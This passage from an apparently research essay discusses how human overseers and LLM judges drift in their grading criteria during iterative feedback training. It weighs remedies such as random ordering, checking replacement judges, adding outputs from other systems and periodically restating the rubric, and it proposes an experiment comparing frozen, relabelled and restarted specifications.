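People can't clear their memory before relabelling. Scholer and colleagues advise showing assessors documents of several quality levels early on, so that they don't base their threshold on one extreme. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) describe random order as a way to stop assessors from overrating documents that a search engine ranked highly. If several overseers each get a different random order, their first impressions will differ and partly cancel out. A single overseer gets no such benefit and may happen to see an unrepresentative first page.

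A fresh overseer has no earlier grades to defend, but if it is a new judge model, its verdicts may differ for reasons unrelated to the goal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a replacement judge can change in strictness, how it reads the criteria and how finely it separates outputs, and that a newer judge isn't predictably stricter. The paper recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of items first. If only the overall level of its scores has shifted, the team can adjust them. If it ranks the items differently, the team has to rescore the old outputs, and if it can't tell the items apart, the team shouldn't use it. New human overseers need the same check on control items. They also can't make up for lost variety if they see only the current system's outputs.

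Outputs from other systems can restore lost variety. In the model above, one output at 8 from another system would move the criteria to 8 at once, however narrow the original system's range had become. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, answers from several models prompted new criteria, although some were probably overfitted. The other systems need to be different enough from the original, because models trained on similar labels may share the same gaps. Older models, human-written examples and deliberately unusual instructions would all widen the range.

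Extra variety can make outputs less useful if the overseer's goal hasn't changed. In PREFER, when preferences stayed fixed, choosing sentences completely at random gave a usefulness score of 0.369 rather than 0.398, though the difference could be due to chance. A team could limit this loss by showing unusual outputs to the overseer but not to users.

The overseer can also restate the goal every few months by writing down what a good summary is without opening the current rubric. Any difference from the rubric then needs an explanation, such as a criterion that the team dropped by accident or added because of a single odd batch. This takes little time, but nobody seems to have tested it on a rubric in long use, and someone who has applied the same rubric for a year may just write it out again. Experiments on coherent arbitrariness also suggest that a restated pass mark could be as arbitrary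 as the first. A second statement would be more useful if someone else wrote it, such as a researcher who relies on the summaries but has never graded them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare a frozen specification, a continuously relabelled one and one that the overseer periodically restarts. The nearest studies each cover part of this. PREFER compared a system that learned from feedback, which scored 0.398, with one that never updated, which scored 0.101. But the second system had no early framing to preserve, because it began by treating all topics as equally important. Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the original model in each round, but left the specification alone.

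A direct test could randomly assign overseers with the same task and starting model to three groups. One would keep its first labels, another would relabel after every round of training, and the third would also periodically set aside its rubric and write a new one after seeing outputs from other systems. Choosing judges for the final systems would be hard, because overseers in the relabelling group might prefer their own system after adapting to it. Each overseer should therefore judge outputs from all three groups without knowing their source, alongside people who will use the summaries and have never graded any. The experiment should also include some faults that can be checked factually, such as a summary presenting a tentative result as settled, so that at least part of the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.
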